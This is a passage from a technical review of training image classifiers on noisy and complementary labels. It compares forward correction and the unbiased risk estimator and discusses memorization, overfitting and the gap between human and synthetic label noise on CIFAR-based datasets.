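Networks can learn a separate answer for each picture. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which deep networks reached near-perfect accuracy on their training labels even after researchers randomized a substantial fraction of them. Random labels have no pattern to learn, so the networks must have memorized them. The paper also cites a 2020 finding that a network's weights have to move far from their random starting values before it overfits noisy labels, which may be why overfitting tends to appear late in training.

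### Forward correction with the exact matrix

In the cleanest tests, a computer changes a known share of the true labels at random, so the researchers know the exact matrix and can give it to the algorithm.

Lv, Wu and Xia (2020) did this in *Matrix Smoothing* with CIFAR-10 and an 18-layer network. They spread the wrong labels evenly over the other nine classes and trained for 150 epochs. The table shows test accuracy.

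| Wrong labels | Right labels | No correction | Forward correction, exact matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 80.60% | 86.23% |
| 40% | 60% | 62.39% | 75.93% |
| 60% | 40% | 39.79% | 62.13% |
| 80% | 20% | 17.58% | 41.43% |

The exact matrix helped at every noise level, but it did not prevent overfitting. Accuracy with forward correction still fell during training, especially after the learning rate dropped at epoch 80. The same network scored 94.18% when all the labels were right.

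In the experiment by Feng and colleagues mentioned earlier, accuracy with the exact matrix peaked early, then fell to the level of an uncorrected network. They trained a similar network for 800 epochs on noisy CIFAR labels and deliberately left out the extra techniques that researchers often combine with forward correction. The paper plots the accuracies but gives no numbers for the peak or the end.

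Forward correction lost its whole advantage in one experiment and only part of it in the other, most likely because training ran longer in the first. But the two groups also used different learning rates, so training length may not be the only cause.

### Where memorization leads

To work out what a fully memorized example looks like, Feng and colleagues assume, unrealistically, that the training set contains every possible picture, each with exactly one randomly drawn label. Training then becomes a separate problem for each picture, because no two examples share an input and the network can fit each one without affecting the others.

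For a picture with label k, forward correction's loss is −log q[k], where q[k] is an average of the entries in column k of the matrix, weighted by the network's class probabilities. This average is highest when all the weight is on the largest entry. The loss is therefore lowest when the network gives probability 1 to the class with the largest entry in that column.

This answer does not depend on the picture. If the classes are equally common, it is the best guess someone could make from the label alone. The network is also fully confident in all of these guesses, so you can't tell from its confidence that many are wrong.

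When the wrong labels are spread evenly and there are not too many of them, the largest entry in each column is on the diagonal. A memorized "cat" label then becomes the prediction "cat", as it would without correction. For unambiguous pictures, both methods should end up with an accuracy equal to the share of correct labels.

Lv and colleagues' uncorrected networks came within 2.5 percentage points of that share at all four noise levels. This is surprising because the test pictures had no labels to memorize. Perhaps a network that has memorized its training set classifies a new picture much like the training pictures it most resembles, and so repeats their wrong labels at the same rate. Forward correction was still 6 to 24 points higher after 150 epochs, so it had not reached the endpoint the theory predicts.

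When the noise is uneven, memorization can remove a class from the predictions. In an example from Feng and colleagues, 45% of birds, 40% of dogs and 33% of cats are labeled "dog", so the network predicts "bird" for any picture whose "dog" label it has memorized. The label "cat" goes to 35% of dogs and 34% of cats, so it leads to the prediction "dog". No label leads to "cat", so the network would never predict that class for a memorized picture. If the three classes are equally common, these predictions are right 43% of the time, against 41% for a network that memorizes the labels as given, so a higher accuracy can hide the complete loss of a class.

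### Counting the same label again and again

The corner is the endpoint of training, and the slope of the loss shows how training gets there. As the proof by Yu and colleagues implied, each step of corrected training moves the network's probabilities towards what Bayes' rule gives when it combines the current prediction with the label, whereas ordinary training moves them towards complete certainty in the label. Feng and colleagues call this difference a softening effect and use it to help explain the early peak, because training at first pushes a corrected network less strongly to memorize a wrong label.

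The softening doesn't last because training applies the same label in every epoch, while Bayes' rule is meant to count each piece of evidence once. By the second epoch, the prediction already reflects the label, but the network updates on the label again as if another annotator had given the same answer. After enough repetitions, the label outweighs everything the network learned from the picture.

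Training may also stop short of the theoretical endpoint. Feng and colleagues point out that the slope becomes very small near the corners, so a network that is nearly certain of one class hardly changes, even if another class would give a lower loss. They argue that a network trained on noisy labels can get stuck on the label it was given. Where training ends therefore depends partly on the order in which the network learns things.

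### What happens with complementary labels

Feng and colleagues study labels that are meant to name the true class. The calculations below, which no published experiment has tested, extend their result to complementary labels.

The proof about corners works for any transition matrix if each picture has one label. For the four-class matrix, we only need to find the largest entry in each column.

| Weak label | Largest entry in its column | Memorized prediction | Share of these predictions that are right |
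|---|---|---|---|
| "not airplane" | 0.5 (bird) | bird | 45% |
| "not automobile" | 0.4 (cat) | cat | 44% |
| "not cat" | 0.5 (airplane) | airplane | 50% |
| "not bird" | 0.5 (automobile) | automobile | 50% |

If the four classes are equally common, the memorized predictions match the true class for 47.5% of the photographs and have an average loss of 0.74. A perfect classifier, which predicts the true class of every photograph with certainty, has an average loss of 1.04. So even with the correct matrix, forward correction on a finite training set gives the perfect classifier a higher loss than one that is wrong more than half the time.

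The uniform matrix doesn't create this problem. Every permissible class has the same entry, 1/3, so the loss reaches its minimum of 1.10 whenever the ruled-out class has probability zero, however the network divides the rest. If the labels contain no errors, a perfect classifier has the lowest possible loss, and training doesn't move the network away from it. This remains true when the labels are biased, because the algorithm uses the same matrix however the annotators behave.

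In the earlier example, the network gave a photograph probabilities of 0.1 for airplane, 0.1 for automobile, 0.6 for cat and 0.2 for bird. One full update on the label "not airplane" raises cat to 0.67 and bird to 0.28. But annotators give that label to 50% of birds and 40% of cats, so each update on it raises the odds of bird against cat by a quarter. Bird overtakes cat at the fifth update and reaches 76% after the tenth and 97% after the twentieth. With the uniform matrix, the first update removes airplane and later ones change nothing.

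Real training is slower, because each step covers only part of this distance and other cat photographs pull the network back towards "cat". Predictions also change less when the network is confident. If it gives cat 99% and bird 1%, a full update lowers cat by only a quarter of a percentage point. A network may therefore memorize the ambiguous photographs long before it starts to misclassify clear ones.

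This account fits the CLImage results, in which forward correction had a larger overfitting gap with the empirical matrix than with the uniform one, but the results don't establish the cause. The calculation describes predictions on training photographs, while the gap measures accuracy on new ones, so the account explains the gap only if the memorized answers also affect predictions on similar new photographs. False labels also complicate the account, because a "not cat" label on a cat pushes the network away from the right answer under either matrix.

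The effect also depends on how the bias varies within a column of the matrix. Suppose workers who see a vehicle always name an animal that it is not, and choose evenly among the animals. The column for "not cat" then has equal entries for airplane, automobile, ship and truck. A model can fit that label on a truck as well as possible and still predict "truck", because all four vehicles tie for the largest entry. Memorizing these labels does little harm, even though they are strongly biased. Harm comes from finer differences within the column, for example if workers say "not cat" more often of airplanes than of trucks. If such differences are small, they push the model only weakly towards the wrong vehicle, and may need many epochs to have an effect.

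A simple test would be to compare the network's predictions on its training photographs at the best and last epochs. If the corner account is right, predictions that change from right to wrong should mostly move to the class with the largest entry in the column for the photograph's label. If the new errors are scattered over the permissible classes, something else is probably responsible.

### Which parts of the theory carry over

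Feng and colleagues assume that the matrix is diagonally dominant, meaning that annotators are more likely to give an item its true class than any other class. Complementary labels reverse this, since the diagonal entry is usually the smallest in its row. The corner result still holds because its proof doesn't use the assumption, and the formula for the slope also holds.

Corrected and uncorrected networks do not end up equally accurate, contrary to the prediction. An uncorrected network that memorizes error-free complementary labels always predicts the ruled-out class, so it is never right on its training photographs. In the four-class example, a network with forward correction would still be right on 47.5% of its training photographs after memorizing every label.

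When correction helps also depends on the type of noise. With diagonally dominant noise, the most common label for a clear picture of a cat is still "cat", so an uncorrected network with unlimited data would classify it correctly. Feng and colleagues prove that in this ideal case correction helps only on pictures where the noise changes the most likely label, and these have to be ambiguous. They use this to explain why the early advantage was larger on the 100-class version of CIFAR, whose finer classes are easier to confuse. With complementary labels, even a clear picture needs correction, because the most likely label is always a wrong class.

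Finally, a network can't get stuck on the class that an error-free complementary label rules out. The matrix gives that class zero probability of producing the label, so as the network's predicted probability for the class approaches 1, the loss grows without limit and the slope stays large. The network can still get stuck on any class the label allows, which may help if it has already learned the right one.

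### How much does lost information explain?

Feng and colleagues also offer a more general reason for overfitting. A true label helps to decide between competing hypotheses about how pictures relate to classes. A noisy label is a scrambled version of the true one, so it can never help more, and usually helps less. This follows from the data processing inequality, the standard result in information theory that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. They conclude that the network overfits partly because its labels contain too little information to guide it to the right solution.

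To test this, the researchers increased the number of noisy labels per picture from one to ten. The accuracy of forward correction with the exact matrix rose steadily and approached that of an ideal method that could pick out all the correctly labeled examples.

The corner argument predicts the same improvement, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Several labels on one picture limit how much any single label can change the prediction. In the four-class example, the network still predicts "cat" for a cat labeled both "not airplane" and "not automobile", even when it memorizes both labels. With two independent labels per photograph, the class with the highest memorized probability would be right 57% of the time instead of 47.5%. Human labels only partly follow this pattern. On the ten CIFAR classes of CLImage, extra labels raised the accuracy at the last epoch but did not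 shrink the overfitting gap.

Lost information also cannot explain why one matrix leads to more overfitting than another on the same labels, because the information in the labels hasn't changed. It doesn't fit the comparison between biased and uniform complementary labels either. At the same noise level, biased labels generally carry more information about the true class, yet Wang and colleagues found a larger gap with human labels than with uniform ones. Lost information is a good reason to expect weak labels to be harder to learn from, but it does little to predict which method will overfit on them.

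### How the unbiased risk estimator falls below zero

Training with the unbiased risk estimator ends differently because its replacement loss can fall without limit. With ten classes and uniform labels, the replacement loss gives ℓ(k), the loss on the ruled-out class, a total weight of −8, and ℓ(k) = −log p[k] grows without limit as p[k] approaches zero.

If the other nine classes share the remaining probability evenly, the replacement loss is 2.3 when p[k] is 10%, −17 when it is 1% and −35 when it is 0.1%. Each further tenfold reduction in p[k] lowers the loss by about 18. The true cross-entropy loss can never be negative, so the negative values aren't a useful measure of how well the network classifies. They would cancel out if the same photograph also appeared with its other possible labels, but it appears with only one.

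In their 2019 paper, Ishida and colleagues observed this on handwritten digits. With a linear classifier, the estimated risk fell below zero at around epoch 100. Test accuracy peaked at about the same time and then slowly declined. A network with a hidden layer of 500 units could fit individual labels more easily, and its estimated risk became negative much sooner. Its test accuracy then dropped sharply.

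Chou and colleagues tested whether the fixed label was responsible by training networks with the estimator in two ways. In one, each picture kept a single complementary label throughout, as in real data. In the other, the computer drew a new label for every picture in every epoch. With fixed labels, the estimated risk became strongly negative, especially in the more flexible networks. With new labels, it fluctuated but did not stay below zero. The formula and the matrix were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference alone.

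The comparison changes two things at once, though, because the network with new labels gets far more information as well as a changing label. Over 300 epochs, its labels rule out nearly every wrong class for each picture, which amounts to revealing the true one. Drawing new labels also requires knowing the true class, so it is useful as a test but not as a remedy.

### Why an unbiased signal can point the wrong way

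Chou and colleagues prove that the estimator's gradient, which the optimizer uses to change the network, is also unbiased. Its average over all the complementary labels that a picture could have received equals the gradient from the true label, but the gradient from a single complementary label can be very different.

A small calculation with ten classes and uniform labels shows why. Suppose a network already gives 91% probability to a photograph's true class and 1% to each of the others. The table shows how strongly one training example pushes each class's score up or down.

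| Training signal | Ruled-out class | True class | Each of the other eight classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.01 | +0.09 | −0.01 |
| Forward correction | −0.01 | +0.009 | +0.0001 |
| Unbiased risk estimator | −8.01 | +0.09 | +0.99 |

The estimator pushes the ruled-out class down 801 times as hard as the true label would. It also pushes each of the eight other wrong classes up about eleven times as hard as the right one. Averaging its signal over the nine possible labels gives exactly the first row of the table, but a photograph with a fixed label produces the same distorted signal in every epoch. Forward correction gives a much weaker signal that points in roughly the right direction.

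At the start of training, when every class has a probability of 10%, the two methods push in the same direction, though the estimator pushes 81 times as hard. As the network improves, forward correction's push on the ruled-out class shrinks along with that class's probability, p[k], while the estimator's push never drops below 8. The estimator's pushes on the other nine classes also tend to even out their probabilities, so fitting a label more closely can erase what the network had learned about which of the nine is right.

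Chou and colleagues measured these effects in real networks. They trained each network on true labels, so that a bad gradient in one epoch would not affect the next, and along the way calculated the gradients the other methods would have produced. The table gives averages over 300 epochs for a deep network on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Mean squared error of the gradient | Squared bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
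| Unbiased risk estimator | 0.0502 | 0.0000067 | 0.101 |
| Forward correction | 0.000202 | 0.000192 | 0.000011 |

Forward correction has the larger bias, but its gradient is closer to the true one, with an error about 250 times smaller. Nearly all of the estimator's error comes from variance, because its gradient changes greatly with the label the picture happened to receive. These sizes are only approximate. In theory, the error should equal the sum of the bias and variance columns, but the estimator's published variance is about twice its published error.

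Chou and colleagues found the same pattern in the gradients' directions. The estimator's gradient pointed the same way as the true gradient when they averaged it over all the possible labels, but in a very different direction when they used one label per picture.

These experiments used uniform labels, and biased labels can add another problem. In the uniform formula, only the ruled-out class has a negative weight. In the four-class example, every label also has a negative weight for one permissible class. The weights for "not airplane" include −0.78 for cat, so the replacement loss on a photograph of a cat with that label falls without limit as the network's probability for *cat* approaches zero. For 32.5% of the photographs, the permissible class with the negative weight is the true one, so the network can lower its loss by ruling out the right answer, even though the matrix is exact and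 every label is true.

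## Does a class-by-class table capture what people do?

A transition matrix assigns the same label probabilities to every photograph of a cat, however clearly the cat is visible. But when people name the class in a picture, they mislabel some cats more often than others, and networks trained on these mistakes perform worse than networks trained on random mistakes drawn from the same matrix. The simplification seems to matter less for complementary labels, since accuracy changed little when researchers redrew those labels from the matrix.

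### Human errors and random errors from the same matrix

The main evidence that the individual photograph matters comes from CIFAR-10N, a dataset introduced in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). Its labels come from 747 Mechanical Turk workers, with three workers labeling each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs. One set of labels keeps a single worker's answer, and another takes the majority vote. A third, the "worst" set, uses a wrong answer wherever at least one of the three workers gave one.

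The researchers tested whether errors depend on the picture by splitting the photographs of each true class into five groups of similar pictures and calculating a separate matrix row for each group. If errors depended only on the true class, the five rows for deer would differ only by chance. They differed clearly, while simulated labels drawn from the overall matrix gave five nearly identical rows. In a statistical test, the probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 10⁻³⁶, but this overstates the certainty because the test regrouped the same human labels ten times and counted each round as new evidence.

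Wei and colleagues then trained networks on the human labels and on synthetic labels generated from the same matrix. They report the difference in accuracy between the two, so each synthetic accuracy below is the human-label accuracy plus that difference.

| Label set | Wrong labels | No correction, human | No correction, synthetic | Forward correction, human | Forward correction, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
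| Majority vote | 9.03% | 87.77% | 92.12% | 88.24% | 92.54% |
| One worker's answer | 17.23% | 85.02% | 91.03% | 86.88% | 91.70% |
| Worst answer | 40.21% | 77.69% | 86.69% | 79.79% | 86.87% |

The uncorrected network scored 92.92% with true labels. Random errors in 9% of the labels therefore lowered its score by less than one percentage point, while the same number of human errors lowered it by more than five.

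Suppose workers label 20% of deer photographs "horse". The table's row for deer is the same whether those errors are random or all fall on one kind of photograph. If they are random, "deer" is still the most common label for every kind of deer photograph, and a network can learn to ignore the exceptions. But if deer without antlers make up 20% of the deer photographs and all the errors fall on them, every photograph in that group is labelled "horse", and the network learns that deer without antlers are horses.

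In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a measure of how clearly a picture's noisy labels indicate its true class. If a picture certainly shows a cat, and 60% of its labels would be "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "bird", its signal is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If a wrong class has the largest share, the signal is zero. They prove that without further assumptions, no method trained only on noisy labels is guaranteed to do better than guessing on pictures without signal, however much data it has.

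Such pictures may be rare. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues estimate that they make up at most about 4% of the worst set, although 40% of its labels are wrong. They also trained a simple linear classifier, with no correction for the noise, on features from DINOv2, a large image model that had learned without labels. It reached 98.80% on one worker's answers and 95.71% on the worst set. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because DINOv2 had seen far more images than the networks there. They do suggest that a network with good features can tolerate most human errors.

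Human errors hurt the uncorrected network slightly more than forward correction, even though that network used no matrix, so the gap in the table does not show that the matrix was at fault either. Other methods had very small gaps. DivideMix, which identifies labels that are probably right and uses the rest more cautiously, had a gap of less than half a point on every ten-class set. With 100 classes, forward correction did about equally well on human and synthetic errors.

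With 100 classes, some of the workers' "errors" correctly name something in the picture. CIFAR's official label for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", but many workers answered "man". A matrix would record this as a general tendency to confuse flatfish with men, although it happens only when someone is holding the fish.

### Errors that networks learn without memorizing

Wei and colleagues also found that networks memorized photographs more easily with human labels than with synthetic ones, counting a photograph as memorized once the network gave some class a probability above 95%. They attribute this to people making mistakes on ambiguous or misleading pictures. But high confidence alone doesn't show whether a network has memorized one wrong label or learned a wrong rule from many similar pictures.

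Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, used a score that can help separate the two. For a photograph with a given label, it is

P(network predicts the label, trained with it) − P(network predicts the label, trained without it).

Suppose networks predict "horse" for a mislabeled deer 95% of the time when that label is in the training set and 5% of the time when it isn't. The score is 0.90, so the networks had to memorize the label. If the figures are 90% and 80%, the score is only 0.10, because the networks learn the same mistake from other photographs.

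Calculating this exactly would require retraining for every photograph. Lim and colleagues instead trained 1,500 networks, each without a random 30% of the labels under study, and compared the networks trained with each label to those trained without it. They used one worker's answers from CIFAR-10N, then repeated the procedure with synthetic labels generated from the same matrix.

Lim and colleagues expected human errors to have lower scores than synthetic ones, but more of the synthetic errors had low scores. This is because a label also scores near zero if the networks never learn it, even after seeing it, which was common for synthetic errors. With human errors, the networks more often gave the wrong label a high probability whether or not they had seen it, which means that they had learned these errors without memorizing them. These errors formed tight groups of similar pictures, such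 as deer labeled "horse" and airplanes labeled "ship" or "bird". The paper shows the pattern in a scatter plot but does not say what share of human errors it covers.

Early stopping offers little protection from labeling mistakes that many similar pictures share. Networks tend to learn general patterns first, and a shared mistake is a general pattern, so they may learn it before the best epoch. This lowers accuracy at both the best epoch and the last, so the overfitting gap between them can be small despite the loss of accuracy.

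Most human errors are probably not of this kind. Du (2025), in *Step-E*, trained a network on the 100-class human labels and gradually dropped the examples it fitted worst. By the end, it had dropped about 45% of the data, including about 77% of the wrong labels. Accuracy rose from 43.3% to 50.4%, compared with 60.5% when training on true labels. If the network had learned most of the human errors as patterns, it would have fitted them well and kept them. Du acknowledges that this filter could miss systematic errors that are easy to learn.

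### Redrawing complementary labels from the matrix

To test whether the photograph matters for complementary labels, Wang and colleagues replaced each human label in the two CIFAR datasets of CLImage with a random one drawn from the empirical matrix. The new labels had the same bias and noise for each true class, but no longer depended on the individual photograph. The table shows the change in accuracy, where a negative number means the network did worse on the redrawn labels than on the human ones.

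| Method | 10 classes | 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Forward correction, uniform matrix | −1.10 | −0.64 |
| Forward correction, empirical matrix | −0.36 | −3.53 |
| Repaired unbiased estimator, uniform matrix | −3.03 | −0.37 |
| Repaired unbiased estimator, empirical matrix | +0.74 | +1.79 |
| Loss −log(1 − p[k]) | −0.67 | −0.28 |
| Gao and Zhang's weighted loss | −2.50 | −0.50 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that label errors' dependence on the picture does not significantly affect accuracy. Most of the results support this, but forward correction with the empirical matrix lost 3.5 percentage points on twenty classes, about a sixth of its accuracy.

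Surprisingly, 16 of the 18 comparisons in the full experiment favored the human labels. Labels drawn from the matrix were slightly harder to learn from here, although they were easier on CIFAR-10N. This is possibly because redrawing spreads the false labels evenly over all photographs of a class, while people may have concentrated them on a few difficult ones.

When the errors are spread evenly, as in the earlier calculation for ten classes, each label carries about 0.04 bits of information. In the extreme case where the same errors all come from random clicks on 39% of the photographs, the other 61% would have perfect labels, and the average would be about 0.09 bits. A network could use the extra information only if it could tell which photographs were difficult.

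The experiment can't show whether the labels' dependence on the picture affects overfitting, because Wang and colleagues report one accuracy difference per method and no overfitting gap for the redrawn labels. But overfitting can occur without that dependence. Lv and colleagues observed overfitting on synthetic labels that depended only on the true class, as did Feng and colleagues.

### Why the picture may matter less for complementary labels

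The CIFAR-10N and CLImage results can both hold because a worker's mistakes affect the labels differently in the two tasks. Suppose a worker takes a deer for a horse. If the task is to name the animal, the label will be wrong. In the CLImage task, if workers choose evenly among the options they think are wrong, this worker will answer "not deer" only one time in nine. The rest of the time the label is true, and someone who recognized the deer could have given it too.

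If workers mistake a whole group of deer for horses, they never answer "not horse" for that group, so a network could still, in principle, learn to classify those deer as horses. But it would have to learn this from the absence of one label in nine, while in the naming task every label in the group is "horse".

The error rates roughly fit this account. Individual workers named the wrong class for about 18% of CIFAR-10N photographs. If CLImage workers misread pictures equally often and one misreading in nine led to a false label, about 2% of the complementary labels would be false. The actual rate is 3.93%, so perhaps half of the errors came from something else, such as careless clicks, which depend less on the picture. The calculation is rough because the two datasets had different workers, and those for CLImage tended to choose classes unlike the one they saw.

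Accuracy may also matter. Networks trained on CIFAR-10N score around 85%, so many of their remaining mistakes are probably on ambiguous pictures. Networks trained on the ten-class CLImage data score below 40% and still get many clear pictures wrong. Errors on ambiguous pictures could matter more if better methods or more labels raised accuracy on CLImage.

### Why did noise-robust losses fail on human labels?

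One group of methods did far worse on human complementary labels than on synthetic ones with a similar amount of noise. These methods use losses that are meant to limit the damage from false labels. The simplest is mean absolute error, which for a prediction p and true class j is

ℓ(j) = 2(1 − p[j]).

Unlike cross-entropy, this loss never exceeds 2. With ten classes, its values for all the classes add up to 18, whatever the network predicts. Labels that fall evenly on all ten classes therefore have the same average loss for every prediction, and with enough data they do not shift the network's predictions toward any class.

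Wang and colleagues tested five robust losses on artificial complementary labels with evenly spread errors. On ten classes, mean absolute error had the highest accuracy of any method in the comparison, at 41.34%. Its accuracy on human labels was 23.09 points lower. Accuracy dropped by between 12 and 22 points for the other four robust losses, but by only 2.2 points for forward correction with the uniform matrix. Since forward correction did about equally well on both kinds of label, a difference in the amount of noise probably can't explain the robust losses' larger drops.

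Late overfitting was not the main cause either. In a separate set of runs on human labels, mean absolute error scored only 19.44% even with early stopping, and 16.30% at the last epoch. On twenty classes it scored less than 7% even on the synthetic labels, so those results do little to explain what makes human labels different.

Wang and colleagues see the collapse as a sign of fundamental differences between synthetic and human noise. The synthetic labels in this test were unbiased as well as independent of the picture, so dependence on the picture may not explain the collapse. If errors and preferences are uneven, the cancellation that protects mean absolute error fails, even if labels depend only on the true class.

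The empirical matrix may also explain the robust losses' low accuracy on the human labels. They were given this matrix for those labels, and it also reduced the accuracy of the repaired unbiased estimator on ten classes. The paper's resampling results do not include the robust losses. Running them on redrawn labels would help settle the question, because those labels keep the bias and the matrix and remove only the dependence on the picture. If mean absolute error still scored under 20%, that dependence would not be the cause.

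### Partial labels from people

Partial labels lie between the two tasks, since workers can tick several classes when they are unsure. Ten workers labeled each CIFAR-10 training photograph for *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*. They produced 502,190 candidate sets containing 712,109 labels, or about 1.4 classes per set. One version of the dataset combines all the classes the workers ticked for a photograph. Another keeps only the largest set from a single worker, and it misses the true class more often than the combined version.

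The resulting tables are uneven. The benchmark tested forward correction by treating each class outside a set as a complementary label. With early stopping, forward correction reached 81.57% on the combined sets and 70.98% on the largest single sets. At the last checkpoint, it reached 80.98% and 70.52%.

These differences of about half a point are much smaller than the overfitting gaps on CLImage. One likely reason is that a set usually rules out several classes at once, which gives much more information about each photograph. But the benchmark uses training settings chosen separately for each way of measuring accuracy, which could hide overfitting by favoring settings that do well at the last checkpoint. It also compares algorithms rather than comparing human labels with labels redrawn from the same table, so it doesn't show how much the picture matters.

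### Why not use a separate matrix for each picture?

Giving each picture its own matrix, T(x), would account for people treating some deer differently from others, but the labels do not contain enough information to determine that matrix. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, a 2020 paper, compares what has to be estimated in each case. A class-level matrix consists of K² numbers, while a matrix that varies with the picture consists of K² functions, each of which may depend on tens of thousands of pixel values or more.

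Labels alone don't determine a class-level matrix or a separate matrix for each picture. Clear pictures can determine a class-level matrix, because all pictures in a class share it. But if every picture has its own matrix, clear pictures provide no evidence about an ambiguous picture's matrix, so several explanations of that picture's labels remain possible.

*Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) gives an example with three classes, in which a picture receives the three labels with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30%. One matrix explains these label probabilities if the class probabilities are about 18%, 59% and 23%, and another explains them equally well if the class probabilities are 13%, 70% and 17%.

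Nguyen and colleagues show that ruling out such alternatives in general requires at least 2K − 1 labels per picture. With ten classes that is 19 labels, while CLImage and CIFAR-10N have three. Even 19 are not enough in practice, because the theorem assumes that we know how often each combination of 19 answers would occur, and a single picture provides only one combination. They therefore generate extra labels from similar pictures, assuming that people label similar pictures in similar ways.

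Every method for estimating T(x) needs some assumption of this kind. *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) assumes that similar pictures should have similar matrices. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other approaches, which assume a limit on the error rate, assume that errors depend on parts of the picture, or require extra information about the matrix. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) divides each picture into a part that determines the true class and a part that causes errors. It proves that the labels determine the matrix if the algorithm can recover the second part. These assumptions may be reasonable, but nobody can confirm them from the noisy labels alone.

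Some recent methods judge each label separately instead of using a matrix. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026), for example, assesses each label's reliability, then corrects the label or changes its weight in training. Others, including *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), still use one matrix for the whole dataset, which that paper estimates with a model trained on a clean subset. De Juan and colleagues also keep the class-level assumption, citing earlier work in which it was effective even where noise may vary between pictures.

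A class-by-class table does not always capture the errors people make. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate such a table did substantially worse when simulated errors depended on the image than when the errors were symmetric.

Mai and colleagues' working hypothesis is that one class-level matrix governs most complementary labels, while a smaller share depends on the picture. They acknowledge that this does not fully describe how people label, but it lets them design a collection procedure around a single matrix.

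## How can the overfitting be detected and reduced?

Early stopping is the simplest way to reduce overfitting, but it normally uses true labels to find the best epoch. Someone with only complementary labels can hold some out and calculate one of two substitute scores, both of which require the transition matrix. Other methods slow memorization, and the largest reported gain on human labels comes from blending similar pictures during training.

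### Estimating the error rate from complementary labels

The unbiased risk estimator also works for the simplest loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Its average over held-out pictures is then an estimate of the error rate. In 2019 Ishida and colleagues proposed using the estimator to choose the learning rate and the stopping epoch, even for networks trained with a different loss. If the network predicts class j for a picture with complementary label k, the formula in Wang and colleagues means that the picture adds

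1 − T⁻¹[k,j]

to the total. With the uniform matrix, this is K − 1 if the network predicted the class that the label rules out, and zero otherwise. So with ten classes, if the labels contradict the network on 5% of the pictures, the estimated error rate is 45%.

Biased labels give error counts that are harder to interpret. Under the four-class matrix, a picture labeled "not airplane" counts as 2.61 errors if the network predicts airplane, 1.78 if it predicts cat and −1.11 if it predicts bird. These values are meaningful only when averaged over many pictures.

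The estimate is also imprecise. Suppose a network is wrong on 60% of pictures and we have 5,000 uniform complementary labels for ten classes. The standard error of the estimate is about 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for 5,000 true labels. About 240 true labels would be as precise as the complementary ones. Some of the chance error cancels when we compare two versions of a network on the same pictures, but with 300 epochs to choose from, an epoch can still score best by chance.

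### The complementary log loss

Lin proposed a score that does not require inverting the matrix. It is the average of

−log q[k], where q = Tᵀp,

over held-out pictures with labels k. This is forward correction's own loss, calculated on pictures that the network has not trained on. If a network has become overconfident by memorizing its training labels, the held-out labels will often contradict its confident predictions, and the score will get worse.

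The log loss ranks models without estimating their error rates. Even a perfect classifier scores 1.04, not zero, under the four-class matrix. The model's confidence also affects the log loss, so the loss can get worse while accuracy improves.

Lin proves a link to accuracy for classifiers that choose the class whose matrix row is closest to q, assuming that each picture has only one possible class. If R is the amount by which the log loss exceeds its minimum, the error rate is at most

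(4√2/γ)√R + 2ε/γ.

Here γ is the smallest distance between two rows of the matrix, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, and ε is the largest distance between a row of the supplied matrix and the same row of the true one. With ten classes and uniform labels, γ is only 2/9. With the correct matrix, the theorem then guarantees an error rate below 10% only if R is less than about 0.000015. The theorem therefore justifies preferring a lower log loss, but it is little help in estimating how accurate a real network is.

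### What the substitutes cost

Wang and colleagues used each score to choose among five learning rates and compared the resulting test accuracy with their benchmark, which used true labels. The table shows some of the results.

| Labels and method | Chosen by error estimate | Chosen by log loss | Chosen by true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 10 CIFAR classes, forward correction, uniform matrix | 33.13% | 31.86% | 34.83% |
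| Human, 10 CIFAR classes, forward correction, empirical matrix | 33.70% | 35.64% | 38.13% |
| Human, 20 CIFAR classes, forward correction, empirical matrix | 17.35% | 18.40% | 20.27% |
| Human, 10 ImageNet classes, 2017 method of Ishida and colleagues | 12.55% | 17.85% | 23.15% |
| Artificial, 10 CIFAR classes, forward correction, uniform matrix | 53.41% | 50.36% | 64.19% |
| Artificial, 10 CIFAR classes, loss exp(p[k]) | 50.98% | 41.61% | 63.29% |

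Neither substitute was consistently better. Wang and colleagues measure the loss of accuracy against whichever substitute did better in each case, and the largest loss was 5.3 points on human labels and 12.3 on artificial uniform ones. But a user without true labels can't tell which substitute is better, and choosing the worse one could lower accuracy by up to 10.6 points on human labels and 21.7 on artificial ones.

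Surprisingly, the accuracy losses were larger on the artificial labels, even though the uniform matrix describes those labels exactly. This is probably because a good learning rate matters more when the labels contain more information. On human labels, accuracy was low even with the best learning rate, so a worse one could not lower it as much.

The score used to choose the learning rate also affects how useful the bias information appears. On the ten human-labeled CIFAR classes, the empirical matrix gave 3.8 points higher accuracy than the uniform one when the learning rate was chosen using the log loss, but only 0.6 points higher when it was chosen using the error estimate. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

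This experiment does not directly show how well the scores detect overfitting, because it tested the choice of learning rate, and the benchmark figures also benefited from using true labels to choose the epoch. Ishida and colleagues used complementary labels to choose both the epoch and the learning rate, but their labels were artificial and uniform. For forward correction, choosing with the unbiased estimator gave higher accuracy than choosing with the method's own loss on one set of handwritten characters (65.4% against 62.0%), but lower accuracy on pictures of clothes (73.5% against 77.5%). They did not compare these results with choosing by true labels.

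### Both scores depend on the matrix

If the matrix is wrong, the scores can favor the wrong model. For example, 3.93% of the ten-class human labels are false. A perfect classifier would disagree with exactly those labels, so the uniform formula would give it an estimated error rate of nine times 3.93%, or about 35%.

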